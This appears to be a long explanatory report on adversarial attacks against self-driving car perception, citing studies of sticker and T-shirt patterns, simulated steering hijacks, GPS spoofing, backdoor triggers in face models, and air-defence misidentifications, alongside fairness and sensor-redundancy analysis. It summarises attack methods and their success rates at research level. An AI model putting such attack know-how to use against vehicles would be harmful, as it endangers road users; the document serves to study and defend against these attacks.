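On harder images, adversarial training clearly lowers a classifier's accuracy when no one has altered the input. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the most robust model classifies 78.8% of unaltered images correctly, and 62.1% when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 4 steps out of 255. The best ordinary model classifies 91.0% of unaltered images correctly, but part of that 12.2-point gap comes from differences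 in network design. Compared with ordinary models of the same design, adversarially trained ones score 8.5 percentage points lower on average.

Suppose the best ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong. The robust model then has the higher average accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 16% of all images:

(91.0 − 78.8) / (91.0 − 78.8 + 62.1) ≈ 0.16

Attacks on cars are surely much rarer than that, while the loss of accuracy would apply on every trip and could affect some groups of people more than others. But average accuracy is an incomplete measure of safety, because an attacker would choose the moment when an error does the most harm. Bunzel's figures are also for image classifiers, the newest from 2024, and the loss of accuracy for a car's detector may differ.

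A defence tested against small changes to every pixel may fail against a sticker. A black sticker on a white letter can change a pixel by almost 255 steps, more than 60 times the limit in the ImageNet test. Developers have to include stickers in training to protect against them, but an attacker may still find a kind of change that the training left out.

Many published defences have also turned out weaker than their developers reported. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, retested more than 50 defended models with a standard set of four attacks. In all but one case they measured lower accuracy under attack than the developers had reported, sometimes by more than 10 percentage points. One reason is gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the model's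 vulnerabilities. The one-step formula then fails to find an adversarial input, but an attack that doesn't need the gradient can still succeed.

### Checking the input

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and checks its input. Software can transform an image before the model processes it, to try to destroy a fragile adversarial pattern, or look for signs of manipulation. The detector that Sahu and colleagues built compares images from three cameras with overlapping views and from two successive moments. If an object appears in one camera but not in another that covers the same spot, or appears suddenly, that may be a sign of manipulation. In their simulations, the detector outperformed existing methods and used less computation.

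That test favoured the detector because it had been trained on the same three kinds of attack. An attacker who knows about the check can try to fool both the detector and the driving software. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks exist but argue that they may be impractical against a system running in real time. Consistency checks are also weaker against a sticker on a sign or a projected line, because every camera keeps recording the same thing.

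Nguyen and colleagues propose detecting attacks by monitoring the car's behaviour. In their tests, a many-step attack running on the car's computer slowed its processing and disturbed the steering, while an attack that overloaded the system mainly reduced the frame rate. The projected lane lines added almost no processing time, so steering was the only one of these signs that could reveal them, but a car could also steer sharply to avoid a child.

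Any such check trades misses against false alarms, as automatic braking does. A detector that checks 20 images a second and wrongly reports an attack in 1 of every 10,000 raises a false alarm about every eight minutes. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but give an attack more time to work. If the car stops whenever the alarm sounds, an attacker can stop it in traffic by triggering the alarm.

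## Do adversarial attacks work on vehicles in use, and has one caused a death?

Some adversarial attacks work on production cars, but most of the published attacks that researchers have tried on them failed. It is harder to say whether one has killed anyone, because a crash caused by an altered sign could look like an ordinary missed detection. Interference with satellite navigation is a separate problem that affects aircraft every day and may have contributed to at least one fatal crash.

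### From a missed detection to a missed stop

A car that misses a stop sign in one image may detect it in the next, and the tracker bridges the gap. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, describe trackers that start following an object after a few detections in a row and drop it only after a run of misses. With the settings of Baidu's Apollo software, that takes four detections and six misses. If an attack hides the sign in a share m of images, and the misses are independent, the chance that it hides the sign in six given images in a row is:

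m⁶

The chance is 13% for an attack that hides the sign in 71% of images, and 0.8% for one that hides it in 45%. One research tracker requires 40 misses, which reduces the first attack's chance to about one in a million.

The misses also have to come at the right distance. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph (48 km/h), so it can stop in time if the system is still tracking the sign 15 metres before the stop line. An attack that hides the sign at 40 metres therefore fails if the detector finds it at 20.

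Wang and colleagues tested whether altered stop signs would make a simulated car fail to stop. They printed full-size signs with published attack patterns, filmed them beside a real road at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector found them. They then applied those detection rates to the simulated car, which used Apollo's planner. The car never passed the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although the five attacks hid the sign in about 45% of images on average and the most effective one hid it in 71%.

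The 71% figure overstates that attack's effect. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and the detector, YOLO v2, never found even an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres. By the same calculation, it missed the ordinary sign in 66% of images, so the attack raised the miss rate by only about 5 percentage points.

The finding that the car always stopped also depends on the set-up. With ten runs at each speed and no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 26%. The simulation dropped detections at random, image by image, whereas real misses tend to cluster, which would help an attacker. The car also braked hard, at 6 metres per second squared. When it braked at 3.4 instead, one of the attacks made it pass the stop line in 20% of runs at 35 mph with Apollo's tracker settings, and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. Braking this gently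 from 35 mph has to begin 36 metres before the line instead of 20, and this attack hid the sign in at least 96% of images beyond 30 metres.

An attacker can also design an attack for the whole system. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that matter for braking, the average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. The rate varied from 10% to 100% depending on the detector and the speed.

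An existing attack on pedestrian detection, a pattern printed on a T-shirt, worked without a redesign. The simulated car hit a pedestrian wearing the shirt in 47% of runs. The table shows the collision rate for each detector, with ten runs per cell.

| Speed | YOLO v2 | YOLO v3 | YOLO v5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 mph | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 mph | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 35 mph | 100% | 80% | 60% |

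Speed matters so much because a faster car has to start braking further from the pedestrian, where the pattern usually hid them more reliably. A redesigned pattern raised the average collision rate to 82%. These simulations modelled only a camera detector. A printed T-shirt doesn't change its wearer's radar or lidar echo, so a car with those sensors might still brake.

### Four production cars

The same research group then tested four commercially available cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, which they borrowed or rented, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They list the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but to protect the manufacturers they don't reveal which of these five models they did not test. One of the four cars recognised only stop signs, two recognised only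 speed limit signs, and one recognised both.

The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they computed the attacks on public research models and tested whether they also worked on the cars. They used three published methods: the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, and later methods by Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022). With two research models and five pairings of car and sign type, this gave 30 combinations, and they ran each one three times.

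| Method | Published success rate on unfamiliar models | Runs in which it hid the sign from a production car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 3 of 30 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 3 of 30 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 30 |

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, it worked every time, in both cases against the stop-sign function of the car that recognised both kinds of sign. No attack worked against that car's speed-limit function. The method with the best published record failed on all four cars, although its developers had reported success against an unnamed production car. A success rate from research models is therefore a poor predictor of how well an attack will work against a particular car.

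Three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, so some of the 28 combinations might work occasionally. Wang and colleagues also tested only on sunny afternoons, on the roof of a car park, at 5 mph. They counted an attack as successful if the car's display didn't show the sign when it should have, whether or not the car drove dangerously. A driver watching the road can still see a stop sign with stickers on it and stop.

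### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Part of the explanation may be a feature that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. They showed a sign to a parked car for one second, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Object tracking typically keeps an object in memory for at most three seconds, but these three cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location.

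To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. A fake sign has to fool the car only once. Let f₁ to fₙ be the chances of success at n separate moments, and assume that they are independent. The chances of success over the whole approach are:

hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

faking: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

If an attack has a 50% chance of fooling the system at each of five moments, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking succeeds 97% of the time. The usual measure, an average over all images, gives 50% for both. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to allow for this memory, the success rate of one hiding attack fell from about 56% to about 7%, according to their conference slides.

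The low test speed probably made it even harder to hide a sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but only about 3 seconds at 35 mph, so an attack that couldn't hide a sign for 22 seconds might still be able to hide it for 3 seconds.

Sign memorisation can't explain all the results, however. The one car that didn't memorise signs resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, while the car on which two of them worked did memorise signs. Differences between the cars' detectors and the research models probably mattered at least as much.

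The same memory makes a fake sign more dangerous, because the car will keep a false reading too. Wang and colleagues did not test fake signs on the four cars, but in 2020 researchers at the security company McAfee reported that a small alteration to a 35 mph sign made the camera of a 2016 Tesla read 85 mph. The car's cruise control accelerated towards the higher speed until the driver braked.

### Attacks on complete driving systems

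Recent studies have attacked whole driving systems, though none attacked a production car while it was driving itself. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three driving programs from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition that uses the CARLA simulator, without changing the programs' code. Printed patterns made all three simulated cars stop in the road.

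Steering attacks were much less successful. They misled the models in two of the programs, TCP and NEAT, but neither car left its lane. Both programs compare the model's planned direction with the route given by satellite navigation, and follow the route if the two differ too much. Even when the researchers replaced the model's output with a constant left turn, the cars stayed in their lanes. When the researchers switched off this route check, the attack worked on TCP but still failed on NEAT, probably because of the controller that turns NEAT's plans into steering commands.

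Wong and colleagues tested only two locations in one virtual town. They also disabled the simulator's lighting effects on the patterns, which should have made the attacks easier. They calculate that TCP's rule alone makes a steering attack impossible in at least 30% of locations in that town.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, report the opposite for steering. They simulated attacks on two driving systems, one of which was TCP, and with each system the attacker diverted the car to a destination of the attacker's choice on 34 of 39 routes. Success fell with distance, from 25 of 26 attempts on routes with one intersection to 20 of 26 on routes with three. The diverted cars ran no red lights, and in a smaller comparison they braked hard less often than cars driving the same routes normally, so a passenger might not notice anything wrong.

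The two studies used different attacks and different versions of the simulator, and perhaps of TCP itself, so their results don't directly conflict. But a rule that stopped one kind of steering attack evidently can't be relied on to stop every kind. Outside the simulator, Sun and colleagues tested only a scale-model car indoors. In one room, their attack turned its steering by an average of 20.5° to the left and 13.1° to the right, compared with 1.4° in normal driving. This shows that the attack can work with a real camera and real light, but the model car did not follow a hijacked route through traffic.

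Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks on small robot cars. Overwriting the steering commands after the model had produced them caused the largest steering error, 0.72 on their scale. An attack on the camera images caused an error of 0.42, and projected lane lines caused one of 0.27. The first two attacks require the attacker to have already broken into the car's computer or network, and someone with that much access doesn't need to fool the perception system.

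The only full-size vehicle in this group was an Audi Q8 test car. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, ran three trajectory models on it at real intersections and altered the data that the models received. The final predicted position was wrong by up to about 8 metres, more than two lane widths, compared with less than 0.08 metres without an attack. But the predictions never controlled the car, and the researchers changed numbers inside the software rather than anything on the road. The experiment shows how sensitive the models are, but not whether an outsider could exploit that sensitivity or whether the rest of the system would correct the error.

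### Interference with satellite navigation

Satellite-navigation signals are very weak when they reach a receiver, so a fairly low-power transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). A jammed receiver usually reports that it has no position, and the crew can switch to another method of navigation, whereas a spoofed receiver gives a false position that may look plausible.

GPS spoofing of aircraft is routine, unlike attacks that use patterns on signs. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and other flight operations staff, estimated that spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day in August 2024, up from about 300 in January. Much of the interference near war zones probably comes from military transmitters intended to disrupt drones and missiles, so its effect on airliners may be unintentional.

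Most affected flights land safely because airliners have other ways to navigate. They carry inertial systems, which calculate position from the aircraft's own movements and drift by roughly a nautical mile an hour. Pilots can also use radio beacons or ask air traffic control for directions. Where an airport has no alternative to a satellite-based approach, interference usually disrupts flights. Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month in 2024 after interference forced two of its aircraft to turn back.

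Spoofing can also weaken an aircraft's safeguards. The ground-proximity warning system compares the aircraft's satellite position with a terrain map, so a false position can trigger a warning to pull up when there is no high ground nearby. A crew that has heard several such warnings may react too slowly to a real one. On some aircraft, the navigation computer uses satellite positions to correct drift in the inertial system, so a false signal can cause a common-cause failure that corrupts both the satellite and inertial positions.

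Cars can have a similar weakness. The rule that kept TCP in its lane works only if the satellite position is genuine, and Wong and colleagues assumed that their attacker couldn't alter that position.

### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 flying from Baku to Grozny crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, and 38 of the 67 people on board died. According to preliminary findings described in *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings* (2026), by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, a Russian Pantsir-S air defence system hit the aircraft as it approached Grozny, and electronic warfare reportedly disrupted its communications completely, so that it disappeared from radar.

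Kazakhstan leads the investigation, with experts from Azerbaijan, Russia and the manufacturer. According to The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage* (2026), Kazakhstan's transport ministry published an interim report on 29 December 2025. By March 2026, the commission had received equipment manufacturers' analyses, including some on GPS tracking and navigation systems, but had not yet announced any conclusions from them.

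The investigation was still open on 1 May. Report's *Kazakhstan continues probe into AZAL crash near Aktau* (2026) is worded more vaguely than the earlier article. It cites preliminary information suggesting that the aircraft may have encountered "external physical and technical interference" near Grozny. That phrase could cover both a missile and jamming, and it leaves unclear how much either contributed.

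Russia and Azerbaijan reached a political settlement in April 2026 that included compensation, and Радио Азаттык's *Лавров* reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, considers all questions about the crash resolved. *Москва и Баку закрыли тему крушения самолёта AZAL* (2026), from the Uzbek news site Вести.UZ, gives the cause as an accidental triggering of air defences. Neither statement is a finding by the investigators or establishes what part navigation interference played.

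The weapons fire is the more likely direct cause, because airliners regularly land safely after losing satellite navigation, while a hit from an air defence system can destroy the controls a pilot needs to land. Interference could still have contributed, either by making it harder to land at Grozny and so keeping the aircraft in danger for longer, or by making the aircraft harder for an air defence crew to identify. The final report would need to confirm or rule out both possibilities. Even if it confirms one of them, the deaths would not have been caused by an adversarial example, because nobody had optimised an input to make a model misread it.

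### What an empty accident record would mean

No adversarial example injured or killed anyone on the road in the experiments above. Wang and colleagues describe the safety hazards of attacks on sign recognition as potential. Nothing in the NTSB's accounts of the Tempe, San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes points to an attack. But these experiments and a few investigated crashes are too small a sample to rule out such a death.

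Even a complete search of accident records could miss some attacks. An attacker can peel off a sticker or switch off a projector before the police arrive, and the car's log may show only that the detector found nothing. The evidence investigators can recover also varies a great deal. They had a camera image from the Ford in Philadelphia, which might have revealed a conspicuous pattern on the vehicle ahead, but no such image from San Antonio.

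Suppose investigators recognise 1 in 10 fatal attacks (an invented figure). The chance that they recognise none of n attacks is:

0.9ⁿ

If investigators recognised 1 in 10 fatal attacks, the chance of an empty record would be 59% after 5 attacks, 12% after 20 and 0.5% after 50. An empty record would therefore make 50 fatal attacks very unlikely, but it would be quite compatible with 5. If investigators recognised 8 in 10, an empty record would make even 2 attacks unlikely, because the chance of missing both would be 4%.

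Satellite-navigation interference is much easier to notice than an adversarial pattern on a road sign. A transmitter affects many aircraft at once, their crews report it, and the position data the aircraft broadcast can show where it is happening. A pattern on a sign may affect only one model of car at one junction, and other drivers will pass it without noticing anything unusual.

Fatal attacks of this kind are probably rare. Someone who wants to cause a crash can remove a stop sign or drop an object from a bridge, which works on every car and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Attacks computed on a research model are less reliable, and failed in 28 of 30 combinations on production cars. In most cars on the road, the attacker would also need the driver not to brake.

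## How do the three causes combine?

An attacker can more easily make a car accept a false signal when low sun has already blinded its camera. Fog can also cause more misses in a detector that already finds children less reliably than adults. Because such problems often occur together, estimating each risk separately and multiplying the results can understate the danger many times over.

### Bad weather and gaps between groups

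Fog, rain and darkness cause a distribution shift if a detector has learned mainly from clear images. One might expect this to widen the gap between groups, since the people a detector barely finds in clear weather are the first it loses. But the gap can also shrink. In the earlier invented example, detection scores followed bell curves centred on 0.70 for adults and 0.55 for children, with a threshold of 0.40. Suppose fog lowers every score by the same amount:

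| Scores lowered by | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% | 16% | 14 |
| 0.15 | 16% | 50% | 34 |
| 0.30 | 50% | 84% | 34 |
| 0.45 | 84% | 98% | 14 |

This has the same effect as raising the threshold. The gap widens in light fog, then closes again in dense fog, when the detector misses nearly everyone.

Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, measured the effect in the CARLA driving simulator, where they could keep the same pedestrians and change only the weather. In each run they filled a virtual town with one type of pedestrian, set one level of fog and collected about 1,000 images. They measured how many pedestrians DETR, a general object detector, found, averaging over ten standards for how closely its boxes had to match the correct ones. The table shows the largest gaps between groups, in points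 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Fog intensity | Gap by body size | Gap by gender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 9.45 | 4.71 |
| 25% | 7.85 | 2.73 |
| 50% | 5.14 | 2.42 |
| 75% | 3.24 | 1.43 |
| 100% | 4.95 | 2.27 |

The gap by body size shrank by about two-thirds up to 75% fog, then grew slightly. Detection generally got worse as the fog thickened, so although children were closer to adults in dense fog, they were detected less well than in clear weather, and less well than adults at every fog level. The difference in confidence scores disappeared only for pedestrians near the car, which helps little at speeds where braking has to start further away. The simulator offered few pedestrian models, and only three represented each body size, so the exact figures could change with other models.

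In photographs of real streets, rain also left the age gap almost unchanged. In the tests by Li and colleagues, rain raised the average miss rate from 17.9% to 29.1% for adults and from 39.2% to 50.6% for children, and the gap was 21.3 points in dry weather and 21.6 in rain. Three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors no longer had a statistically significant age gap in rain, probably because the sample was small. The percentages imply only 20 children in the rainy images, so each child changes a miss rate by 5 points. At night, the gap for children was about 3 points wider, an increase that Li and colleagues report as statistically significant.

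Image contrast had no consistent effect on the age gap, which Li and colleagues measured at 18.1 points in the highest-contrast images, 21.1 in the middle group and 18.3 in the lowest-contrast images.

For skin tone, the result depended on which photographs Pathiraja and colleagues used. On a full collection of labelled photographs, DETR detected lighter-skinned people more often at every level of artificial darkness. When they removed photographs that showed people of different skin tones together, DETR detected darker-skinned people more often. In photographs that annotators had marked as dimly lit, it detected both groups about equally well, but it detected lighter-skinned people better in good light.

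There is therefore strong evidence that poor conditions make detectors miss more people in every group, but mixed evidence on whether they widen the gaps between groups. A developer who tracks only the gap could see it shrink in dense fog and conclude that the detector had improved, even though it was missing more people in every group. Tracking the miss rate for each group in each kind of weather is more informative.

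### Groups that are easier to attack

A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still be easier to fool about one of them. A classifier divides all possible images into regions, one for each answer, and an image close to the border between two regions needs only a small change to cross it. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, measure how much margin a group has with this quantity:

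I(τ) = share of the group that the model classifies correctly and that lies further than τ from the border

An attacker who makes changes of the same size to every image can fool a classifier much more often for one group than for the rest. Nanda and colleagues call this robustness bias. In their illustration, a classifier gets every point right, yet the same small change causes errors on 70% of one subgroup and 30% of the other. An audit that measured only ordinary accuracy would find no difference between the subgroups.

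Nobody can calculate the distance to the border exactly for a large neural network, so Nanda and colleagues estimated it in two ways. The size of a successful attack gives an upper limit. Averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of an image gives a lower limit, within which the answer will very probably stay the same. They tested both estimates on a simple model whose border they could calculate. The attacks correctly indicated whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 of 151 cases, and the averaging method did so in 101.

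Further experiments used models trained to estimate age from face photographs. Images labelled Black and images of people aged 40 to 60 were less robust in every fully trained model, while images labelled Asian and those of children under 15 were more robust. Pedestrian detectors miss children most often, so a group that is hard to detect may not be the easiest to attack. But estimating age is a very different task from detecting pedestrians, and none of these experiments used a pedestrian detector.

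Some attackers tamper with a model's training instead of the finished model's input. In a backdoor attack, they train the model to give a wrong answer whenever a certain trigger is present. *FIDA* (2026) describes such an attack on face-analysis models, with triggers such as glasses, lip colour or facial hair. The attack's success varied among five race groups. People who wear glasses for ordinary reasons could also set off the trigger by accident, perhaps more often in some groups than in others. The researchers have not yet measured how often that happens.

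An attacker can create a bias on purpose. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) presents attacks that make a medical-imaging model miss more disease in one chosen demographic group. In one dataset, the attacks worked against every targeted group. They were fairly selective, although an attack on patients aged 60 to 80 also affected those aged 40 to 60. An auditor who found that a model missed more disease in one group would probably suspect unbalanced data before sabotage.

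### Telling an attack from a fault

A false lidar point 15 metres ahead of a car could come from a fog droplet, a failing circuit or an attacker's laser pulse. If the log stores only the point's distance and brightness, all three can leave the same entry. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, 2016) lists spoofing and jamming alongside malfunctions and coding errors as possible causes of failure in autonomous weapons. It adds that the parts of a complex system are so interconnected that it may be unclear which one has gone wrong.

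Comparing logs from several cars can help distinguish a faulty lidar from an attack. A failing circuit produces false points wherever the car goes, while a roadside attack device also affects other cars with the same sensor at the same spot. The comparison doesn't help if the attacker used the device only once. A mechanic who mistakes an attack for a malfunction and replaces a healthy lidar leaves the car as vulnerable as before.

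Degraded sensors make a false signal more convincing, since they provide less evidence against it. Suppose a counterfeit radar echo makes the software 90% sure that a car has stopped ahead, which is odds of 9 to 1. The camera finds no car there. If it misses 2% of cars in clear weather, and we ignore its false alarms, the odds become:

9 × 0.02 = 0.18 to 1

If the camera detects no car in clear weather, the probability that one is there falls to 15%. In glare that makes the camera miss 95% of cars, the odds are still 9 × 0.95, or 8.55 to 1, and the probability stays at about 90%. A counterfeit echo that the software would largely discount at noon could therefore make the car brake at sunset. This assumes that the software adjusts the camera's miss rate for glare. If it still uses the clear-weather rate, it will reject true echoes as well as false ones.

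### Why multiplying failure rates misleads

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian 0.01% of the time:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose that dense fog, present 2% of the time, raises both miss rates to 30%. Each sensor can still average 1% if it misses about 0.41% the rest of the time. The chance that both miss is then:

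0.02 × 0.30² + 0.98 × 0.0041² ≈ 0.0018

The joint miss rate is 0.18%, which is 18 times the product of the two sensors' average miss rates, although neither average has changed. About 99% of the joint misses happen in fog.

The general rule, for sensors with miss rates r₁ and r₂ that vary with the conditions, is:

P(both miss) = average(r₁) × average(r₂) + covariance(r₁, r₂)

The covariance is positive when the two rates rise and fall together. It is zero if fog doesn't affect one of the sensors, and a radar that missed 1% of pedestrians in all weather would bring the joint rate back to 0.01%. It can also be negative. If darkness raised only the camera's miss rate to 30% and fog raised only the lidar's, each for 2% of the time and never together, both would miss the same pedestrian 0.0065% of the time. Two sensors with different weaknesses can therefore both miss a pedestrian less often than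 two independent ones. The rule holds only if the misses are independent within each condition, which may not be true when a parked van hides a child from both sensors.

Testing only in clear weather makes the error worse. Engineers would measure a miss rate of 0.41% for each sensor and multiply the two rates to get a joint miss rate of 0.0017%, less than a hundredth of the true figure. They can avoid this error by counting joint misses directly. In 10,000 encounters with pedestrians that include the normal share of fog, they should find about 18 joint misses, compared with the one expected if the sensors failed independently.

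A driver supervising a Level 2 car is similar to a second sensor. Drivers may be least attentive on a long, empty motorway at night, where the detector may also be worst at finding a stopped car. Both fatal Ford crashes of 2024 happened on motorways at night, and neither driver was watching the road.

An attacker makes the averages even less useful. Glare may be present only 2% of the time, but someone who waits for it can attack in glare every time.

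### The Tornado over Kuwait

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. Patriot is a highly automated air defence system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them by how they fly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry.

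The battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Tornado had just begun its descent when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was heading straight for them. The system sent the object an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. It received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

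The Board identified eight contributory factors. Here are the main elements, with the category in this subject's terms that fits each one best:

| Element | What the Board found | Closest category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Tornado's IFF | A fault, probably a power failure, kept it silent | Sensor malfunction |
| Patriot's classification criteria | They were so broad that a descending jet met them | Functional insufficiency |
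| Unencrypted IFF codes | The battery had not loaded them | Procedure |
| Communications | The battery's equipment was still on its way from the United States | Logistics |
| The crew's decision | Doctrine and training taught them to fire early and trust the system | Training |
| The Tornado's route | Planners had not considered the positions of Patriot batteries | Airspace planning |

The software counted the missing IFF reply as a sign that the object was hostile, although a loss of signal is usually easy to handle safely. The Tornado's crew didn't know about the fault, because some power failures triggered no cockpit warning. Ground staff had checked the encrypted IFF before engine start and found it working, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the flight. Procedures existed for returning without IFF, but the crew would have used them only if they had known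 it had failed.

The classification criteria resemble algorithmic bias in the statistical sense, since the system did badly on an unusual case, a friendly jet without IFF descending towards a battery. But people wrote the criteria instead of training a model on data. They based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

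The summary contains no evidence of an attack on the battery's sensors or the Tornado's IFF. The Board ruled out external damage to the IFF and concluded that the navigator had not switched it off.

Several safeguards failed because the battery lacked its own communications equipment and could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay at another battery. This left its crew knowing less about which aircraft were nearby, and the Board believed it may also have made the unencrypted IFF codes harder to obtain. Multiplying the chance of missing codes by the chance of a poor overview would therefore have understated the risk, as with two sensors in fog. Even loaded codes might not have saved the Tornado. If a power failure had disabled its whole IFF, it couldn't have answered an unencrypted signal either.

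Waiting before firing might have helped more. The Board concluded that the system would probably then have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But instructing crews to wait would have left them less time to respond to a real missile.

Friendly aircraft also far outnumbered enemy missiles. A Defense Science Board task force (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 flights. But according to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), those were two of its 11 engagements, or 18%. The US Army Research Laboratory called that rate unacceptable. A system that rarely mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile can still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it fires.

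Ivor Caplin, then a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). The inquiry supports him, although it concluded that a reply from the encrypted IFF would have been enough to prevent the shootdown.

### A safeguard that contributed to the next shootdown

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders ordered Patriot batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's study of operator vigilance after the war, describes how this second check failed.

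Electromagnetic interference with the radar produced a false ballistic missile track. A battalion-level officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare for a possible launch. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the non-existent missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it. The interference had the same effect as spoofing, although Hawley doesn't suggest that anyone caused it deliberately.

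The US Air Force then stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask first, so in Hawley's view the rule removed Patriot from combat. The rule caused no deaths in that war, because no more ballistic missiles came. Before the rule, Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. If the rule had been in force then, Patriot might have let some of those missiles through.

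The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley is less confident in this, because people are bad at staying alert for long periods while a machine does the work. He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

### Agreement between sensors and lower thresholds

The same conflict occurs in cars. Requiring two sensors to agree before a car brakes prevents a single false signal from triggering the brakes, but it also lets a single missed detection keep the car from braking.

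An attacker who controls one sensor can exploit either rule. The following table uses invented figures in which each sensor misses 10% of obstacles and reports a false one 1% of the time, and the sensors' errors are independent. The last two columns show how often an attacker with full control of one sensor succeeds.

| The car brakes when | Missed obstacles | False braking | Attacker adds a false obstacle | Attacker hides a real one |
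| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either of two sensors detects something | 1% | 2% | 100% | 10% |
| Both of two sensors agree | 19% | 0.01% | 1% | 100% |
| Two of three sensors agree | 2.8% | 0.03% | 2% | 19% |

A third sensor eases the conflict considerably, unless fog or glare affects two of the three at once. But UNIDIR's paper warns that redundancy can itself cause accidents, because extra parts interact in ways that operators don't foresee and can encourage operators to take more risks.

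Lowering the confidence threshold would let a detector catch some of the children it misses in fog, but it would also cause more false braking, and fog makes that increase larger. Pathiraja and colleagues found that in dense fog DETR could report nonexistent pedestrians with a confidence as high as 0.8. A threshold of 0.75 would therefore accept some false detections while rejecting many real pedestrians, whose scores fall with distance and fog.

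Driving more slowly avoids part of this trade-off, if the car recognises the fog. At lower speed, missing a pedestrian and stopping unnecessarily both do less harm, and the car has time to collect more images before it must brake.

### Fairness and resistance to attack

Adversarial training can make a model harder to fool on average while leaving some classes poorly protected. *GF-Score* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Benz and colleagues in which accuracy under attack differed by more than 30 percentage points between classes.

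*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) attributes this to training on the average error, which treats every class alike. Cats resemble dogs, birds and deer much more than they resemble cars or lorries, so an attacker can make a classifier mislabel a cat with a smaller change to the image. These results concern image classifiers, but the same could happen in a car's software if, for example, a cyclist is easier than a lorry to confuse with a pedestrian.

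One remedy combines adversarial training with the minimax rule for the worst-off group. For each class c, the training program searches for the most damaging change δ to every image, then improves the class with the highest error:

minimise over θ: max over c of [average over images in c of max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y)]

Other methods give vulnerable classes more weight or vary the strength of the training attacks by class. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, changed the training labels instead. They report 53.50% better robustness and a 5.73% reduction in class imbalances compared with standard adversarial training, along with higher accuracy on unaltered images. Robustness and balance between classes therefore don't always conflict, although balance improved much less than robustness.

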